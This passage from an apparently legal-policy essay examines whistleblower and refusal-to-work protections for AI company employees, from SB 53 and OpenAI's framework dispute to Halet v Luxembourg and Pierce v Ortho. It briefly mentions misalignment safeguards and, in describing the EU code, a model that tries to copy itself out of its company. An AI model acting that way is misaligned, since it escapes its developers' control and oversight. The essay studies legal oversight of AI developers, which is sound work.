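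The Midas Project's reading seems somewhat better. OpenAI wrote other conditions, such as internal or external deployment, into the safeguards column, so it could have put autonomy there too. Another table already requires a report on misalignment safeguards when a model combines long-range autonomy with High capability in any tracked area. On OpenAI's reading, the cybersecurity row would add very little to that requirement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary written before the dispute, described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. Still, OpenAI can fairly argue that a safeguard should be read together with the risk it is meant to reduce.

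In the model's safety report, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions. It also acknowledged that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. In outside testing, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on hard hacking tasks over tens of hours, but the security firm Irregular found that it solved none of the challenges in a test of complex, multi-stage attacks.

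The choice of reading matters because OpenAI did not claim to have met the stricter one. It monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and said this would not have been adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal deployment.

OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. The Midas Project replied that the company could not prove the model lacked autonomy and should have clarified the wording before the release. Nolan reported that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so in February the allegation had led to no official finding.

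The Midas Project made its accusation from outside the company, but an OpenAI engineer could have made the same one to the attorney general and lost her job. She would have needed only reasonable cause to believe there had been a breach, even though the attorney general would need an actual breach to win a penalty. A company that had described its own wording as ambiguous would struggle to call her reading unreasonable. If OpenAI had released the same model in December 2025, she would have been reporting a broken promise that SB 53 did not yet make binding.

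### Other laws that can bind a company to its word

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act forbids deceptive commercial practices. Under FTC policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The commission has often used this rule against companies that broke their own privacy policies, and it could also use it against companies that break safety promises. The FTC Act does not itself protect whistleblowers, but an employee in California who reports deception is reporting a violation of a federal statute, so section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code should cover her.

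Materiality is the weak point of such a case. A hospital that buys an AI agent probably cares whether the developer tested it as promised. But someone who uses a chatbot to write emails may never have considered whether the company tests if it would help make nerve agents, and the FTC would have to show that the promise was likely to influence customers like them.

Securities law forbids material misstatements to investors, including investors in private companies. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX after fatal crashes. Boeing neither admitted nor denied the charges. An AI company that told investors a model had passed tests it had failed could face a similar case. But courts tend to dismiss remarks such as "safety is our priority" as too vague for an investor to rely on, and a promise is generally fraudulent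 only if the company did not intend to keep it when making it. Employees also face a gap in protection beyond the limits of Sarbanes-Oxley, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the Dodd-Frank Act protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC.

OpenAI has an additional obligation because a charity founded it. In September 2025, when the company wanted to change its structure, the attorneys general of California and Delaware told its board that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that they would enforce this, according to MLex (2025). But a mission is much less specific than a framework, so an employee would struggle to show that a particular release had violated it.

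Developers of general-purpose AI models can sign a code of practice that sets out how they may comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the act's requirements. Enforcement was due to begin in August 2026, a year after the companies first had to follow the code (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*).

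Signatories also promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks from their models, if the person has reasonable grounds to believe it is true. This is in effect a voluntary danger trigger, since it does not require a violation. It covers harmful manipulation, as well as cyberattacks directed by people, which SB 53's danger trigger leaves out. But the company makes the promise to the regulator, so an employee who lost her job would still need a law that let her sue.

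New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to SB 53 but requires more detailed frameworks and gives companies 72 hours instead of 15 days to report incidents, according to Kodama and Chen. Workers in New York can use section 740 to report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the Act. The frontier bill that Illinois legislators passed in 2026 relies more on annual independent audits. An audit could reveal a broken promise that employees had not noticed, and if a company refused to hold one, employees could report the refusal as a plain violation.

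The table compares what employees could do under these laws if their company broke a public promise about conventional explosives, as in the altered test case.

| Law | What the employee reports | Would it cover this promise? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Breach of the framework, or a false statement about it | Probably, despite the argument over definitions |
| FTC Act, section 5 | Deception of consumers | Only if the promise mattered to customers |
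| Securities law | A material misstatement to investors | Only if it was specific and investors had reason to rely on it |
| EU code of practice | A systemic risk | Doubtful, since such explosives are not among its specified risks |
| RAISE Act | Breach of the act's rules | Possibly, for a worker in New York from 2027 |

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no legal force, so it does not belong in the table. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump and agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. An employee who reported only that her company had never appointed an auditor would not be reporting a violation of law. She would be reporting one if the company had copied the commitment into its SB 53 framework, or had falsely told the public that an auditor had checked its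 precautions against catastrophic risk.

### Whether the law rewards weak promises

If a company is liable only for breaking its promises, it can reduce its liability by promising less. For example, employees of a developer that keeps 19 of its 20 specific commitments have a violation to report. If a competitor promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards" and then uses almost none, its employees may have no violation to report, though its models are probably more dangerous.

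SB 53 does little to prevent this. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. Companies only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, similarly told Fortune that a company could adopt any safety plan it chose, and change it as needed, so long as it did not violate the plan or lie about it.

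A change to Anthropic's scaling policy, its published rules for developing more capable models, may seem to prove the objection. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 did. Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

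The new condition is about competitors, which suggests commercial pressure more than fear of the attorney general, although the timing is suggestive. The largest penalty for a single violation, $1 million, is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. That is too little to make a company keep an expensive promise, so it is also unlikely to be the main reason for dropping one. Anthropic also supported SB 53 while the legislature was considering it.

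Anthropic had published a separate framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025, and treated the scaling policy as voluntary. If the policy was never legally binding, SB 53 gave the company little reason to weaken it. But the arrangement shows that a company can also limit its liability by keeping its ambitious promises in a document that the law may not cover. An employee who reported a breach of the voluntary policy would have to argue that the company had misled the public about how it managed catastrophic risk, which is harder than showing that it had violated its SB 53 framework.

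OpenAI's plan to reword its framework fits the objection more closely. The new wording will add a condition to a safeguard that many readers thought was unconditional, which will give future employees less to report. OpenAI says it always meant this, which may be true. The commentary on its 2025 framework already said that the document "isn't much of a commitment" months before SB 53 became law, so companies evidently write loose promises even without the threat of a penalty.

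Two revisions are too few to show how the law affects what companies promise. A better test would compare every large developer's framework before and after January 2026 and count the commitments specific enough to check whether the company kept them. If specific commitments became rarer in binding frameworks but not in voluntary policies, that would be good evidence for the objection.

### Minimum standards, audits and a separate danger trigger

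Legislators could respond by setting a minimum for what a framework must contain. SB 53 lists the topics but lets the company decide what to promise about each. A stricter law could require the company to state, for every hazard, which test it will use, what result counts as a failure and what it will do after a failure. The company could still choose a low pass mark, but it would have to publish it, and its employees would know exactly when a result failed to meet it.

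The EU code already contains rules of this kind. According to Kodama and Chen, a signatory's security goal must cover at least non-state outside attackers and insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the company. Signatories must also have independent evaluators examine each new model unless it is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. The code recommends at least 20 business days for evaluation before release, so an employee can check whether the testers got that long. The drawback of fixed rules is that a test that is demanding today may be trivial for next year's models, and a legislature is slow to replace it. A regulator could update the rules faster if the legislature gave it the power.

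An outside auditor can check whether a company has kept its own safety promises, but a company with very weak promises would pass easily. In 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added annual audits of this kind to SB 53. They would have begun only in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Later amendments removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception for false statements. An audit of the precautions themselves, like the one in the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would help with weak promises only if the company had to act on the result.

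A separate danger trigger is the most direct solution, because a company cannot remove it by editing its framework. SB 53's danger trigger is too narrow to help the tester, but one like the AWPA's could protect her whether or not the framework mentioned explosives. The framework would still be useful, because a breach of it is easier to prove than a danger.

A withdrawn promise can also support a report of danger. Suppose a company has said for two years that releasing a certain kind of model without a certain safeguard would be unsafe, then deletes the statement because a competitor has overtaken it. Its employees can no longer report a breach of the promise, but an employee who believes the release is dangerous can cite the company's earlier assessment to support that belief. Unless the company's published justification gives some evidence that the risk has fallen, it will be hard to argue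 that her belief is unreasonable.

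## International standards that protect disclosures beyond illegality

A danger trigger covering any serious hazard would be new for American AI companies, but international bodies have recommended one to governments for more than a decade. Their texts are based on harm to the public, with lawbreaking as one example. Most are soft law, which governments may ignore. The case law of the European Court of Human Rights does bind the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, but the United States is not a member.

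### Four sets of recommendations

The text with the most official backing is the April 2014 recommendation by the Committee of Ministers, which represents the Council of Europe's member governments. The Council of Europe's *Protection of Whistleblowers* (2014) contains the recommendation and an explanatory memorandum. The recommendation defines a whistleblower as someone who, through work, learns of and reveals "a threat or harm to the public interest". It calls for national laws to cover at least violations of law and human rights, as well as risks to public health, safety and the environment, so such a risk is enough even without a violation.

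One of the recommendation's 29 principles fits the tester's case almost exactly, and few statutes are as explicit. Under this principle, a worker should not lose protection solely because "the perceived threat to the public interest has not materialised", provided that she had reasonable grounds to believe her information was accurate.

The recommendation leaves "public interest" undefined because governments disagree about what it includes. According to the memorandum, each legislature should define the term clearly enough for people to know what the law covers before they speak. Each state may also adapt the principles to its own legal system, and an employee cannot sue her employer for ignoring them.

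In 2015 David Kaye, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, made a similar proposal in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur to the General Assembly*. He recommended protecting anyone who discloses information that they reasonably believe is true and amounts to "a threat or harm to a specified public interest", such as a violation of law, waste, or harm to public health or safety. The word "specified" means that legislators would have to list the interests that qualify. Kaye also wrote that potential whistleblowers should not have to analyse precisely whether the law penalises what they have seen, and that their motives should be irrelevant.

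A special rapporteur is an independent expert whose reports do not bind governments. Kaye was interpreting the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The United States has ratified the Covenant, but the Senate attached a declaration that the Covenant's main articles are not enforceable in American courts without further legislation. A dismissed employee in California could therefore quote Kaye's report in support of a legal claim but could not base the claim on it.

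The Tshwane Principles, named after the South African city where the drafting ended, deal with national security secrets. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *The Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information* (2013) describes them as guidance for people who draft or apply secrecy laws. Their list of reportable wrongdoing includes dangers to public health and safety as well as crimes. According to the Council of Europe, they would protect public servants, and contractors working for intelligence agencies, who go public under four conditions:

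- the information concerns wrongdoing by the government or its contractors;
- the person tried to report it first, unless no effective body existed or reporting risked retaliation or the destruction of evidence;
- she disclosed only as much as was reasonably necessary;
- she reasonably believed that the public interest in disclosure outweighed the harm.

These conditions could matter to someone who discovers a danger in a model her company has built for an intelligence agency. The principles are not law, although more than 500 experts from over 70 countries contributed to them and the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe welcomed them.

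Transparency International (2018), an anti-corruption group with no power to make law, has drafted principles for national legislation. They list "danger to health, safety or the environment" separately from criminal offences and breaches of legal obligation. The list only gives examples, so other kinds of wrongdoing could qualify too.

None of these texts sets a minimum probability of harm or number of victims. That favors the tester, but if a legislature copied their wording, judges would have to decide the hardest questions about her case.

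### From Guja to Halet

The European Court of Human Rights decides whether states have respected the European Convention on Human Rights, including the right to freedom of expression in Article 10. Iacob Guja, who ran the press office of Moldova's Prosecutor General, lost his job after giving a newspaper letters that suggested political interference in a criminal case. In 2008 the court ruled that his dismissal violated Article 10, and set out six criteria for such cases:

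- whether the employee had other ways to raise the matter;
- the public interest in the information;
- whether the information was authentic;
- the harm to the employer;
- whether the employee acted in good faith, which here covers both honest belief and motive;
- how severe the punishment was.

*Guja* referred to "illegal conduct or wrongdoing", which left some room to protect disclosures about lawful conduct. In 2011 the court accepted that a German care worker's report of staff shortages at a home for the elderly was in the public interest, describing the problem as "shortcomings" in care. The leading case on lawful conduct followed in 2023.

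Raphaël Halet worked in Luxembourg for the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), which obtained favourable tax treatment there for multinational companies. In 2012 he saw a television programme about these arrangements, based on documents that a former colleague had copied. Halet offered the journalist more documents and handed over 14 tax returns and two covering letters. PwC dismissed him, and a Luxembourg court convicted him of offences including theft and breach of professional secrecy. The appeal court fined him €1,000. It accepted that he had acted in good faith and that the documents were genuine, but thought they contained no "essential, new and previously unknown information" and that the harm to PwC outweighed their value.

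A smaller panel of the European Court of Human Rights upheld that result in 2021. The ruling caused considerable alarm among people who work on whistleblower protection and media freedom, according to Voorhoof's *Case Law Strasbourg Halet v Luxembourg Luxleaks Grand Chamber strengthens whistleblowers protection* (2023). The Grand Chamber, the court's highest formation, ruled for Halet by 12 votes to 5 in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023).

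The tax practices were legal, so the majority had to explain why revealing them deserved protection. They identified three kinds of information that can justify breaching a duty of confidentiality. Information about unlawful acts carries the most weight, followed by information about acts that, "although legal, are reprehensible", and then information about a matter that sparks public controversy over whether it harms the public interest. The majority added that the information may concern private companies, and that people in other countries may have an interest in it.

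They rejected the requirement that information be new, reasoning that public debates continue over time and that sometimes several people have to raise an alarm before the authorities act. This would help an AI employee who confirmed a danger that outsiders already suspected, because the company could not defeat her claim merely by pointing to earlier press reports about weak safeguards.

The majority also reasoned that, although employees should normally report internally first, it would have been pointless for Halet to ask his managers to stop PwC's ordinary, lawful business. In such a situation, an employee may go directly to an outside body and, where necessary, to the media, a route the AWPA would not protect.

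Finally, the majority weighed the value of the disclosure against all the harm it caused, including damage to PwC and its clients, the theft of the documents and the breach of professional secrecy. PwC had suffered some damage to its reputation, but its turnover grew again after a difficult year. The majority concluded that the public interest in the tax debate outweighed all the harm, and the court awarded Halet €15,000 in damages and €40,000 in costs.

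### The dissents and what remains uncertain

Four of the dissenting judges objected mainly to the category for matters of public debate. They wrote that almost anything could fall within it, even the health of a political leader or the contents of a politician's bank account. A journalist may be free to publish such information, but they did not think this should excuse the doctor or bank clerk who leaked it. They also thought the Luxembourg judges had applied the *Guja* criteria faithfully and were entitled to reach a different result. Judge Kjølbro, who dissented separately, also rejected the new category.

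This criticism has force, but it weakens the case for protecting warnings of danger less than it might seem to. None of the five dissenting judges argued that only illegal conduct should count. Four of them classified the practices Halet exposed as reprehensible, and said that the majority could have decided the case without the new category. Knowingly releasing a dangerous model would be a more natural example of reprehensible conduct than reducing a company's tax bill.

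The majority never stated clearly which category Halet's information belonged to, although the category affects how much weight the information deserved. They also did not define "reprehensible". They described the category for public debate as concerning "the functioning of public authorities", so it may not cover a dispute about a private company's product unless government policy is also involved.

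More fundamentally, an employee must predict how a court will weigh six criteria that have no order of priority. The Grand Chamber praised the Luxembourg appeal judges for applying the criteria one by one, but it reached the opposite result. Halet waited just over ten years after handing over the documents to learn that the law protected him. Foegle (2023) argues in *New Wine in Old Bottles* that the court still does not give whistleblowers a safe way to speak out. An employee who must choose between reporting and keeping her job can get little guidance from a test that experienced judges cannot apply consistently.

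### The EU directive and the purpose of a rule

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 is more predictable but comes closer to requiring a violation. It requires member states to protect reports of "breaches" in listed fields of EU law, including product safety, public health and consumer protection. Article 5 defines a breach as conduct that is unlawful or that defeats "the object or the purpose" of the rules, so the term also covers abusive practices that comply with the rules' wording.

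A company might try to avoid the extra duties that the EU's AI Act places on the most powerful models. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The company could stop training just below that figure and make the model just as capable by letting it reason for longer before it answers. An employee could argue that this defeats the purpose of the threshold, even if the company counted its operations correctly.

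The AI Act applies the EU Whistleblower Directive to reports of "infringements" of the act. This protection took effect in August 2026. An employer might argue that "infringements" covers only unlawful conduct, and not lawful conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. The employee could reply that the act applies the whole directive, including the directive's definition of a breach, which covers both. It is unclear which reading is right, and the employee would have to speak before any court had settled the question.

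More basically, the clause applies only if there is a rule whose purpose the company can defeat, so it helps with loopholes but not with hazards that legislators have never considered. In the tester's case, an employee in the EU could point to the AI Act's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which include serious effects on public safety. If her employer's model is powerful enough for that duty to apply, approving a release with a safeguard that users can bypass might defeat the duty's purpose or even breach the duty itself. The directive covers potential breaches only if they are very likely to occur, so she would have to show that the release was very likely, but she would not have to show the same of an attack.

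The directive is also more favorable to employees than the Strasbourg case law in two ways. It lets them choose between reporting internally and reporting to an authority, and it has no good-faith condition, as a German whistleblower group pointed out to the European Court of Human Rights. Employees need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and that the directive covers it.

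### Countries that list danger in their statutes

Some national laws protect private-sector employees who disclose dangers, without requiring a court to balance every interest at stake. Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added whistleblower protection to the Employment Rights Act, covers disclosures about danger to "the health or safety of any individual" as well as crimes and breaches of legal obligation. Danger to one person is enough, whereas SB 53 requires more than 50. The worker must still meet the public-interest requirement, and may face the argument that a danger is "likely" only if it is more probable than not.

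Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act 2014 copies the British wording on danger but has no general public-interest test, and it makes the worker's motive irrelevant. Kaye cited it as a model for that reason. The act excludes matters that the worker or her employer is responsible for detecting, unless they involve the employer's own act or omission. The exclusion should therefore not cover a safety tester's disclosure of her employer's decision to release an AI model.

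Australia strengthened the whistleblower rules in its Corporations Act in 2019. An employee may report misconduct or "an improper state of affairs", which expressly includes conduct that "represents a danger to the public or the financial system". ASIC, the corporate regulator, confirms in its guidance that a significant risk to public safety can qualify even if nobody has broken a particular law. The employee needs only reasonable grounds to suspect the danger. However, the act protects reports to senior managers, directors and certain federal regulators, but not to every supervisor.

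The Australian act sets a higher threshold for telling a journalist or member of parliament about a danger. The employee must first have reported to a regulator, and must reasonably believe that there is a substantial and imminent danger to health, safety or the environment. This seems sensible for AI. A confidential report to an official exposes few secrets, so the law can accept weaker evidence for it than for a newspaper article that might also teach attackers how to bypass a safeguard.

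New Zealand's Protected Disclosures (Protection of Whistleblowers) Act 2022 defines serious wrongdoing to include "a serious risk" to public health, public safety or the health or safety of any individual. The Act covers both private and public organisations. To be protected, a worker must believe on reasonable grounds that serious wrongdoing is happening or has happened, and must not act in bad faith.

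| Law | Danger a worker may report | Grounds required | Main difficulty for the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 1998 | Danger to any individual's health or safety | Reasonable belief that the information tends to show it | Whether a 1% chance of an attack means that people are likely to be endangered |
| Ireland, 2014 | The same | The same | The same |
| Australia, since 2019 | Danger to the public or the financial system | Reasonable grounds to suspect | Whether she reported to a listed recipient |
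| New Zealand, 2022 | Serious risk to public safety or any individual's safety | Belief on reasonable grounds | Whether a 1% chance is a serious risk |

The tester would have a better claim under any of these laws than under SB 53, because none of them depends on the type of weapon or requires the model to act without human supervision. New Zealand's wording may suit her best, because people commonly call a small chance of many deaths a serious risk, whereas an employer can more easily argue that a small chance is not a danger. The company could object that no wrongdoing had happened before the release, but her managers had already decided to go ahead.

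### What the recommendations have changed

Britain protected disclosures about danger before any of the four sets of recommendations existed, so they cannot have caused that protection, and Ireland largely borrowed Britain's wording. In 2019 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe noted with satisfaction that 21 member states had passed whistleblower laws, at least in certain fields, since the council's first texts on the subject. That is weak evidence of influence, because the list includes Britain, whose main act dates from 1998, and because a law that covers only corruption does not protect someone who reports a dangerous product.

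France's 2016 whistleblower law protected reports of a serious threat or harm to the general interest, a definition that closely resembles the Council of Europe's from 2014. A 2022 reform removed the word "serious". The EU, which could make its rules binding, chose a narrower definition based on breaches. Governments thus accepted narrower enforceable duties than they had recommended to themselves in 2014.

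The recommendations have most clearly influenced judges. In *Halet*, the majority cited the Council of Europe's text in deciding that protection depends on a person's actual working relationship rather than her formal status as an employee. They also drew on its memorandum and on Kaye's report for the principle that a whistleblower who makes a reasonable mistake should keep her protection. These non-binding texts thus became part of binding law, though only within a test that still leaves employees unsure whether they will be protected.

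A legislature that wants to use these texts should copy their lists and leave the balancing to the courts that need it. An employee can use what she knows to consider whether a report concerns a risk to public safety, even if the answer is sometimes debatable, but she cannot know how much her disclosure will harm the company's clients or how a judge will weigh that harm against the value of a public debate.

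### The test case under Halet

*Halet* has no legal force in California. If the tester instead worked in Germany, whose 2023 whistleblower law mainly protects reports of violations, she could ask a German labour court to take the European case law into account when deciding whether her dismissal was lawful.

She meets most of the criteria. She told her managers before approaching the authorities, and she never went to the press. Her test records are authentic, and she can show that she checked her results, as the court requires of whistleblowers as far as circumstances allow. If she had no grudge or hope of personal gain, her good faith should not be in doubt. The European court has also called dismissal without notice the heaviest penalty in labour law.

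The main dispute would be over the public interest. She would argue that it is reprehensible to release a model after a tester has shown that its safeguards can be bypassed to get substantial help with a bombing. The company would say that every product carries some risk and that responsible people disagree about whether a 1% chance of an attack is acceptable. If the judges agreed with the company, her report might count only as a contribution to public debate and so carry less weight. But the harm from her disclosure would also be small, since an official who received her results in confidence would be unlikely to pass them to competitors or terrorists. She would probably win on either view, but she could not have been sure of that in advance.

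If the tester had gone straight to a newspaper, she could not be sure that the court would excuse her under *Halet* from reporting internally. Halet could not have persuaded PwC to give up lawful tax planning, but the tester's managers could repair a safeguard without abandoning their business. Publication might also show attackers how to bypass the safeguard, and the court would have to weigh that public harm against her.

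Winning in Strasbourg would not necessarily restore her job. The court rules against states, not companies. It could find that Germany had failed to protect her freedom of expression and award her money, but it could not order the company to take her back. The court has said that states may have to protect employees' speech against private employers. But Halet had also complained about a criminal conviction, which the state had imposed, and the court did not have to decide in *Halet* how far that duty goes when a private company dismisses someone for revealing a lawful danger.

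## The right to refuse dangerous work and its limits for AI researchers

Most of the laws discussed so far protect people who pass on information. An employee can also object to a danger by refusing to work on it, which avoids some of the risks of speaking because she need not disclose anything outside the company. When OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, it said they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers dispute this, and one believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. A company would struggle to accuse an employee of leaking if she had only said no to her manager, though it could call her insubordinate.

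Refusal also does less for the public. A colleague may do the work instead, and officials may never hear about the problem.

### The workplace-safety rule and Whirlpool

An American worker who thinks her workplace is dangerous is normally expected to ask OSHA to inspect it and to keep working in the meantime. Under the Labor Department's rule, 29 CFR 1977.12, an employer may ordinarily discipline someone who refuses normal work because of an alleged hazard, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2019). The rule makes an exception for a worker who meets all of these conditions, which OSHA's *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work* also sets out:

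- she genuinely believes that she faces an imminent danger;
- a reasonable person in her position would agree that there is a real danger of death or serious injury;
- she has no reasonable alternative to refusing, such as a safe assignment;
- the danger is too urgent for the usual enforcement process;
- where possible, she has asked her employer to correct the danger, without success.

The US Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). At Whirlpool's household appliance plant in Marion, Ohio, a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor caught parts that fell from overhead conveyors. Maintenance workers sometimes had to step onto the screen, and several had fallen partly through it. On 28 June 1974, a worker died after falling through a section that the company had not yet replaced with stronger mesh. The company then forbade workers to step on the screen or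 its frame.

Two maintenance workers, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, still thought the screen was unsafe. On 9 July they asked the plant's safety director how to contact OSHA. He told them, but added that they "had better stop and think" about what they were doing. Deemer called OSHA that day. The next night a foreman ordered both men to work on a section of the old mesh, apparently against the company's new instruction. They refused, and the company sent them home without pay for the remaining six hours of the shift and put written reprimands in their files.

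Whirlpool argued that Congress had rejected a right to refuse in 1970, when it dropped a proposal known as "strike with pay" from the workplace-safety bill. Justice Stewart, writing for a unanimous court, replied that the proposal had concerned slower hazards. It would have given employers 60 days to deal with toxic substances, and Congress had mainly objected to making employers pay workers who stayed away. He thought the rule suited a law meant to prevent deaths, since inspectors cannot be in every workplace around the clock. He also noted that the rule gave workers little power. They could not order the company to repair the screen or clear other people from the area, and they risked dismissal if a court later found they had acted unreasonably.

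The court held that the reprimands were discrimination but left open whether the loss of six hours' pay was too. The rule does not itself require employers to pay for the time, but an employer that paid other idle workers and not the ones who refused might still be discriminating. *Labor and the Supreme Court* (1981), a government review of that year's rulings, therefore slightly overstates the opinion by taking it to mean that employers never have to pay.

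The main problem for AI researchers is that the rule covers a worker who refuses "to expose himself to the dangerous condition", in the words of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exercise of any right afforded by the Act*. An AI researcher is usually safe at work and fears harm to people outside the workplace. She would also struggle to show urgency if the release was weeks away, even though OSHA has no process for inspecting a model.

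### Section 502 and the Canadian procedure

Congress enacted section 502 in 1947, when it amended the National Labor Relations Act. Under this section, employees who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" at their place of employment are not on strike. That matters if their union has promised not to strike, or if the employer wants to replace them permanently. In a 1974 case about coal miners who refused to work under foremen accused of falsifying airflow records, the Supreme Court held that workers needed objective evidence of the danger, not just an honest fear. An AI tester might well have objective evidence of a danger, but the danger would not be at her place of employment.

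Section 7 of the same act covers more subjects, protecting employees who act together over their working conditions, including by striking over safety, whether or not they have a union. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that AI staff could make good use of it, because two employees are enough and many safety issues, such as the size of the safety team, are also workplace issues. But employees who strike over a danger unconnected with their working conditions lose their protection against dismissal, according to the essay. Section 7 also excludes supervisors, who could include the head of a safety team.

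Canada's federal labour code, which covers industries such as banking and airlines, handles a refusal in stages:

1. The worker tells her employer that she is refusing and why. The employer must investigate immediately, in her presence, and write a report.
2. If she still thinks the work is dangerous, members of the workplace health and safety committee investigate.
3. If the dispute continues, the employer must notify the federal labour authorities, who can investigate and decide. If they find a danger, they order the employer to deal with it. If they do not, she must go back to work, though she can appeal.

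While officials investigate, the employer may give a worker who has refused a dangerous task other reasonable work. It may assign the task to a colleague only after telling that person about her refusal and reasons. Once the process is over, it may discipline her only if it can show that she wilfully abused the right to refuse.

The Canadian procedure protects workers who make an honest mistake much better than the American one. Under the American rule, Deemer and Cornwell had to refuse first and then wait more than five years to learn that the rule was valid. But the Canadian right is nearly as narrow in scope, because it covers only danger to the worker or another employee. An AI company could copy the procedure without that limit. If a tester declined to prepare a release, her refusal would start an investigation, and whoever took over the task would know why she had refused.

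### Refusal rules that protect the public

Lawmakers have extended the right to refuse work to cases where the task could plainly hurt other people. The table gives the main conditions in three sets of transport rules, as OSHA summarises them.

| Workers | What they may refuse | Danger required | Whose safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck drivers | Operating a vehicle in a hazardous condition | Real danger of accident, injury or serious impairment of health | The driver's or the public's |
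| Seamen | Duties their employer orders | Real danger of injury or serious impairment of health | The seaman's, other seamen's or the public's |
| Railway and transit workers | Working in hazardous conditions, or authorising the use of hazardous equipment, track or structures | Imminent danger of death or serious injury, with too little time to remove it | Not limited to the worker's own |

In each case the worker must normally have told the employer about the problem first. Truck drivers may also refuse to break a federal safety rule, and railway and transit workers may refuse to break a federal safety law.

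The railway clause on authorising equipment is the most interesting for AI because an inspector who refuses to approve a stretch of track is in much the same position as a tester whose approval a company wants before a release. But the inspector can point to an immediate danger, such as a cracked rail that a train is about to cross. A safeguard that users can bypass is also a defect, though the harm may come months later and depends on someone else deciding to commit a crime.

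According to LegalFix's *What constitutes “a reasonable fear of serious injury?”*, the Energy Department's rules protect its contractors' employees when they refuse to take part in an "activity, policy, or practice" if a reasonable person would think taking part carried a substantial risk of a serious accident or injury. A neighbouring section of the rules includes injury to members of the public. The employee must ask her employer to remove the danger before she refuses, and must report her reasons within 30 days of refusing.

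### Conscience clauses in medicine

Medical conscience clauses protect workers who refuse a task even if it is not dangerous. The American ones began with the Church Amendments, which Congress first passed in 1973. They forbid certain federally funded institutions to punish medical staff who refuse, on religious or moral grounds, to help with abortions or sterilisations. In 1974 Congress added a wider clause for institutions with federal grants or contracts for biomedical or behavioural research. It protects health care workers there who refuse, on the same grounds, to assist with any lawful health service or research activity.

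A similar clause for AI would suit researchers whose fears are hard to prove. A court would only have to decide whether the researcher sincerely objected, not whether a 1% chance of an attack was a real danger. But the clause would also protect someone who objected to a harmless project for reasons nobody else shared. Medicine limits that problem mainly by naming the particular procedures staff may refuse, so that hospitals know them in advance, but the 1974 clause has no such list.

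Courts have also interpreted the medical clauses narrowly. In 2010 the Second Circuit held that a nurse who said her hospital had forced her to assist with an abortion could not sue under the Church Amendments, which left enforcement to federal officials. In Britain, the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that two senior midwives in Glasgow could refuse to take a hands-on part in abortions but not to supervise the staff who did. Many AI researchers are even further removed from the harm they fear than those supervisors. Someone who makes training more efficient contributes to every later use of the model without taking a hands-on part in any of them.

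### Grace Pierce and the saccharin formula

The Supreme Court of New Jersey's decision in *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980) is probably the closest American precedent for an AI researcher who refuses to continue a project. Grace Pierce directed one of the main research sections at Ortho. In spring 1975 she was the only medical doctor on a team developing a liquid form of the diarrhoea drug loperamide for infants, children and elderly people.

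The proposed formula contained saccharin, which some scientists suspected of causing cancer. The team agreed the formula was unsuitable for the United States, and a version with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months. By 28 March everyone except Pierce had decided to go ahead with the proposed formula anyway, apparently because the marketing division wanted them to. Ortho would now prepare an application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test the drug on people.

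Pierce objected in a memo and then told her supervisor that continuing would violate her understanding of the Hippocratic oath. He took her off the project and asked her to choose another. Her salary would have stayed the same, but she felt that he was demoting her, and she resigned on 17 June. For the appeal, the court assumed that the dispute over loperamide was the only reason she lost her job.

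She lost by six votes to one. The majority did create a right to sue, which New Jersey's highest court had not recognised before, for employees whose dismissal is "contrary to a clear mandate of public policy". They then found no such mandate in her case, for three main reasons:

- Pierce had called saccharin controversial rather than harmful. She accepted that her supervisor was entitled to his opinion, and her lawyer did not plan to offer expert evidence of the danger.
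- The work she refused could not hurt anyone by itself. No patient would take the drug unless the FDA allowed the tests.
- The Hippocratic oath was too general to forbid research that did not yet involve people.

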